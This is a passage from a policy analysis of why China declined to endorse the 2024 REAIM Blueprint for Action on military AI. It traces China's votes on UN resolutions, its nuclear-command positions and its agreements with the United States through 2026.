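None of them was speaking only about China, and the idea is attractive partly because it could apply to some of the other governments that stayed out. It also accounts for the change since 2023. If it is right, China can be expected to keep supporting general principles and to avoid texts about how armed forces put them into practice. Its absence from the Political Declaration fits that pattern.

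However, China had itself proposed training, risk assessment and tiered regulation, so it was not opposed to concrete measures as such. The Blueprint also gives no real guidance on implementation. If China declined to endorse it out of worry about concrete measures, it must have been more worried about the next document than about this one. Brekelmans's talk of action gave some grounds for that worry, but no Chinese official is on record expressing it.

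### The nuclear passage

An explanation based on nuclear weapons fits the timing, because the Blueprint mentions them and the earlier Call to Action does not. GZERO Media linked China's decision to a disagreement that was already public. In the summer of 2024, Tarun Chhabra, technology director at the US National Security Council, had said that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that all countries should sign up to this. According to GZERO, the White House had disclosed that China refused to make such a commitment. Experts told the outlet that China had indicated to the UN that it opposed any wartime use of nuclear arms and favoured human control of powerful weapons, but had avoided direct official statements on the matter.

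Discussing the 2026 text, RSIS researchers offered a broader motive: nuclear-armed states do not want any conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That may be true in general, but the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan all accepted the passage in Seoul. The first three had written the formula, so they gave up nothing by accepting it, but Pakistan accepted it without having written it.

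Within ten weeks of the summit, Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in a meeting with President Biden in Lima. This weakens the explanation that China did not endorse the Blueprint because it wanted to keep open the option of letting machines decide. A narrower nuclear explanation is still possible, because the two leaders spoke only about the decision itself, whereas the Blueprint also covers the actions that inform it and carry it out. China may have been willing to affirm human control over the decision but not over those actions. It may also have preferred to give its assurance directly to Washington instead of at a summit of 96 countries, using words that three other nuclear powers had chosen.

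China also offers its own reassurances about nuclear weapons. Defending Chinese policy on 26 September, Zhang cited no first use, self-defence and keeping the arsenal at the minimum level that national security requires. These commitments cover when China would use the weapons and how many it needs, but not how people and software share the work of command. China says little about its command system and might not have wanted to start doing so in a REAIM document.

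According to RSIS, the A Coruña text does not call for human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use, yet China also declined to endorse it. The nuclear passage may have been enough to prevent China's endorsement in 2024, but omitting the subject from the later text did not regain it.

### Other paragraphs China may have disliked

Three more parts of the Blueprint touch on known Chinese complaints. Paragraph 6, which calls for strong controls to keep military AI from "irresponsible actors", is the most likely to have bothered China. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe how the Dutch government, under American pressure, restricted exports to China by the chip-equipment maker ASML, citing concerns about irresponsible or unethical use. ASML had suspended some of these exports by the start of 2024, between the two summits. The Netherlands had also co-founded REAIM, so Chinese officials had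 reason to wonder whether "irresponsible actors" included China.

Shen's complaint about technological barriers fits this reading. In the same speech, he asked states to support a Chinese draft resolution on the right to peaceful uses of science and technology. But the paragraph also protects access to AI outside the military, and China wants to reduce proliferation too. Qiao-Franco and van Beek also stress that China fears isolation from the global economy and its technology, which would normally be a reason to join. That fear may have mattered less in Seoul, where India and most of Southeast Asia also did not endorse the Blueprint.

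Paragraph 19 mentions the US-led Political Declaration. A government that objects to exclusive groups could see this as recognition of one, though it would be a minor reason to reject a whole document.

The third possibility concerns cyber operations. The Blueprint lists them among the military uses of AI that need particular attention, and it also affirms that international humanitarian law applies to military AI. Shen warned in October that applying this law to cyberspace too hastily could give some states an excuse for cyber warfare while there is no agreed way to prove who carried out an attack. Chinese lawyers may well have noticed that the Blueprint includes both points. Yet the later UN resolution also affirmed that humanitarian law applies to military AI, and China did not oppose it or abstain. Delegations' 2024 comments on the drafts would show which of these paragraphs, if any,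 China tried to change, but neither China nor the hosts appear to have published them.

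## What China supported and declined after Seoul

### The Lima statement

Xi Jinping and President Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and their governments affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes this statement as an affirmation about military AI. The agreement took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. If so, Chinese and American officials were already discussing the subject when China declined the Blueprint in September, which fits the idea that Beijing preferred to give Washington this assurance directly.

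The Lima sentence covers less than the Blueprint's paragraph 5. Suppose an armed force used AI to combine satellite and radar data into a warning of incoming missiles, and its leader then decided whether to retaliate. That would satisfy the Lima sentence, because a person made the decision. The Blueprint would also require human control and involvement in producing the warning if the warning was critical to informing the decision. Neither text explains what control means when a leader has a few minutes to accept or reject a machine's recommendation.

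The two governments did not build on the statement for some time. When Xi met President Trump in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation. But CNAS reported that the leaders did not discuss it in depth and that there had been no further talks by May 2026.

### The first UN resolution

The Seoul hosts had meanwhile taken military AI to the UN General Assembly. Until then, governments had discussed the subject in groups outside the UN, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The draft resolution of 16 October 2024 had 22 sponsors, including all five Seoul hosts and the United States, according to the General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). The Assembly adopted it on 24 December as resolution 79/239, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions.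 China voted in favour, according to the official roll call, and only Russia and North Korea voted against.

Much of the resolution resembles the Blueprint. The Assembly affirmed that the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law apply to military AI. It listed an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks, and asked states for safeguards that include "human judgment and control over the use of force". It also called for assistance to developing countries.

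But the resolution omits several passages of the Blueprint that China might have disliked. It has no nuclear clause. The Blueprint called for strong controls against "irresponsible actors", but the resolution mentions only proliferation to "non-State actors", which cannot mean China. The resolution also does not mention the Political Declaration or REAIM. The Assembly acknowledged "national, regional, subregional and global efforts" in general, and the only forums it named are the CCW expert group, the UN Disarmament Commission, the Conference on Disarmament and the Security Council.

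The sponsors did not change the text between October and the vote, so China won no late concessions. China voted for the resolution even though it uses the phrase "responsible application" throughout and the Assembly defined that phrase with little more than adjectives such as "human-centric" and "trustworthy". This vote counts against one of Jin Liang's explanations for China's later refusal in A Coruña, that "responsible use" is vague.

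China was one of many states that voted for the resolution but had not endorsed the Blueprint. Others included India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. Almost a hundred more states voted for the resolution than had endorsed the Blueprint.

### China's 2025 submission

In the resolution, the Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Thirty-one member states, including China but not the United States, replied by the April 2025 deadline, according to the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025).

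The Foreign Ministry's submission is organised around the five principles from Seoul. In it, China said that military AI should help reduce collateral casualties and proposed a system for testing and assessing applications according to their risk. Each country would write its own laws and ethical guidelines "based on their national conditions", leaving enforcement to national governments.

In its submission, China supported the UN's "due role" but also welcomed "inclusive platforms for discussion by all parties". It did not say that military AI should be discussed only at the UN, and a REAIM summit could qualify as such a platform if China thought the hosts had invited widely enough. The submission does not mention REAIM, the Blueprint or nuclear weapons. The Secretary-General's summary records several other governments' concern about AI in nuclear command systems.

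### The votes of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 the Assembly voted on three more resolutions about AI and weapons. China's support was less consistent than the year before, and the United States had reversed its position.

| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239, military AI (2024) | 159, 2, 5 | For | For, and a sponsor |
| 80/58, military AI (2025) | 167, 5, 5 | Almost certainly for | Against |
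| Lethal autonomous weapons (2025) | 164, 6, 7 | Abstained | Against |
| 80/23, AI in nuclear command systems (2025) | 118, 9, 44 | Abstained | Against |

Resolution 80/58 continued the work of the first resolution and set up informal exchanges among states in Geneva. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists every state that voted against or abstained. China is in neither group, and it was present to vote on other texts at the same meeting, so it almost certainly voted in favour. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored this resolution too, as RSIS pointed out.

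The United States helped sponsor the first resolution but voted with Russia against the second. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* covers this reversal. China appears to have supported the resolutions whether or not the United States did, which weakens the idea that China bases its decisions mainly on the US position.

Although China prefers to work through the UN, it abstained on the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, along with Iran, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and two others. The resolution called on the members of the CCW, where China had presented its own position paper in 2021, to complete the elements of "an instrument" on these weapons, with a view to future negotiations. China may support talks but become more cautious as they approach binding rules, or it may not have wanted the Assembly to press a body that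 decides by consensus. The voting record is compatible with both explanations.

### Human control of nuclear command systems

Resolution 80/23, which Mexico led, was the Assembly resolution closest to the Blueprint's nuclear passage. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", including systems that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states that had not done so to publish policies and doctrines saying that such systems would not by themselves start a decision to use nuclear weapons. China abstained, as did India and Pakistan, according to RSIS (2026).

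China abstained on the resolution even though the preamble gives China some credit, since it takes note of the Lima statement and urges other states to make similar ones. The preamble then quotes the longer formula from paragraph 5 of the Blueprint and attributes it to France and the United Kingdom. The operative paragraphs go well beyond the Lima statement because they cover whole systems and call for published doctrine. China may have objected to either.

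Every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, regardless of what it had said elsewhere about human control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, even though they wrote the broader formula in 2022. Pakistan abstained, even though it had endorsed the Blueprint, including its nuclear passage. China's abstention should therefore not be treated as resistance to human control as such.

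Governments without nuclear weapons were divided as well. In an automatic transcript of the committee debate, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan says it abstained because a text on this subject should balance AI's risks against its opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the sponsors had not addressed what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in search of agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had withheld their support anyway.

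No Chinese explanation of the vote has come to light. But China does vote against nuclear texts when it objects strongly enough. On the same day, it was one of only five states to oppose a resolution on a "common roadmap" to a world without nuclear weapons, which, among other things, called on nuclear-weapon states to honour their promises not to threaten states without such weapons. Its abstention on AI and nuclear command was milder than that vote and than the American, British, French and Russian votes against the AI resolution.

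### A Coruña

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. According to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the summit's Pathways to Action at first, and neither China nor the United States was among them. The report also implies that China endorsed neither of the documents from the two earlier summits, but China did endorse the one from The Hague.

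Support had fallen by more than 40 percent since Seoul, so China was not the only country losing interest. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign anything jointly. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones bound by them. He said Russia and China were "moving very fast".

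The REAIM text lacks most of what analysts think China disliked in 2024. It leaves out nuclear weapons, the Political Declaration and "irresponsible actors", although one paragraph on data tampering mentions "non-state actors, including terrorist groups". It also cites resolutions 79/239 and 80/58, both of which China had apparently supported. None of those objections can therefore explain why China declined again, at least on its own.

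The Pathways to Action is more practical than the Blueprint. It invites governments to:

- assess the legal, humanitarian and operational risks of a system before using it
- test systems for defined uses and certify them where appropriate
- keep audit trails and report incidents
- appoint a coordinating official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer"
- share information about national oversight and methods of legal review
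- explore visits to one another's facilities.

This supports the view that China avoids documents about how armed forces put principles into practice. However, the text only "invites" these steps, and those that would reveal the most to outsiders apply only where "consistent with national security". The text went beyond China's own proposals mainly on openness to other countries, and even there Li Chijiang told the summit that China would "maintain policy transparency".

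The document also builds explicitly on the Blueprint, and one paragraph invites participants to raise awareness of the Blueprint's "approaches and principles" among their own companies. By endorsing the new document, China would have agreed to promote the Blueprint, including the nuclear passage, after declining to support it. That could have been a reason not to endorse the new document even if China had no objection to the rest of it.

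Li, a deputy director-general of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation. According to Geopolitechs' translation of the ministry's readout, he asked countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage" and safeguard strategic balance. He again presented the five principles, now under the heading "human-centered military artificial intelligence".

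Li also said China would press ahead with "intelligentization", its term for building AI into the armed forces, in line with its security needs and global trends, while refraining from an AI arms race. He cited China's use of military AI in peacekeeping and humanitarian assistance. The translated readout contains no objection to the Pathways to Action and no reason for declining it.

### Access to technology at the UN in 2026

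The exchanges set up by resolution 80/58 were to run for three days in Geneva in June 2026, according to RSIS. China's position there and its votes on the military AI drafts of that autumn are unclear. Its own priority in the First Committee is clearer from the Chinese resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology, which the committee adopted on 31 October, Beijing time.

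Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the resolution strengthens the role of the UN and protects developing countries' right to use technology peacefully. It also urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). Mao said it was the fourth such resolution China had submitted since 2021. CRI reported that by 4 December the full Assembly had also adopted it, and the ministry was saying that barriers in science and technology go against the popular will.

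The resolution reverses the emphasis of the Blueprint's paragraph 6, though it is not specifically about military AI. It starts with access and treats restrictions as needing justification. China has kept bringing this subject to the UN for five years, which is much more effort than it has visibly put into any text on how armed forces should use AI.

### Talks with Washington and the Shenzhen understanding

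China and the United States took up AI again at their leaders' meetings in 2026. At the Beijing summit in May, they discussed a protocol to stop non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In September, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump also said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

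These plans mostly concerned advanced AI in general, not armed forces. Still, the alert channel resembles a suggestion in the Pathways to Action that governments consider "crisis-communication arrangements" to reduce the risk of unintended escalation. China had declined to endorse that idea at a summit of 85 countries seven months before it agreed to a version of it with one rival.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

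Bessent described the scope of the new understanding in two ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A ship's defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile would break a rule covering any military decision, but probably not one limited to major actions. Under the narrower rule, a commander could order an attack and leave the choice of individual targets to software. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that the two countries affirmed in Lima, although the new understanding extends beyond nuclear weapons.

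This account comes from a television interview with Bessent, an American official whose main business in Shenzhen was economic, and China may describe the agreement differently. The agreement would have required little change in Beijing's position, because Chinese diplomats have asked for human control of "relevant" weapon systems since 2021. It is also close to the Blueprint's paragraph 9(e), on "appropriate human involvement" in military AI. If Bessent described the agreement correctly, that paragraph is unlikely to have kept China from endorsing the Blueprint.
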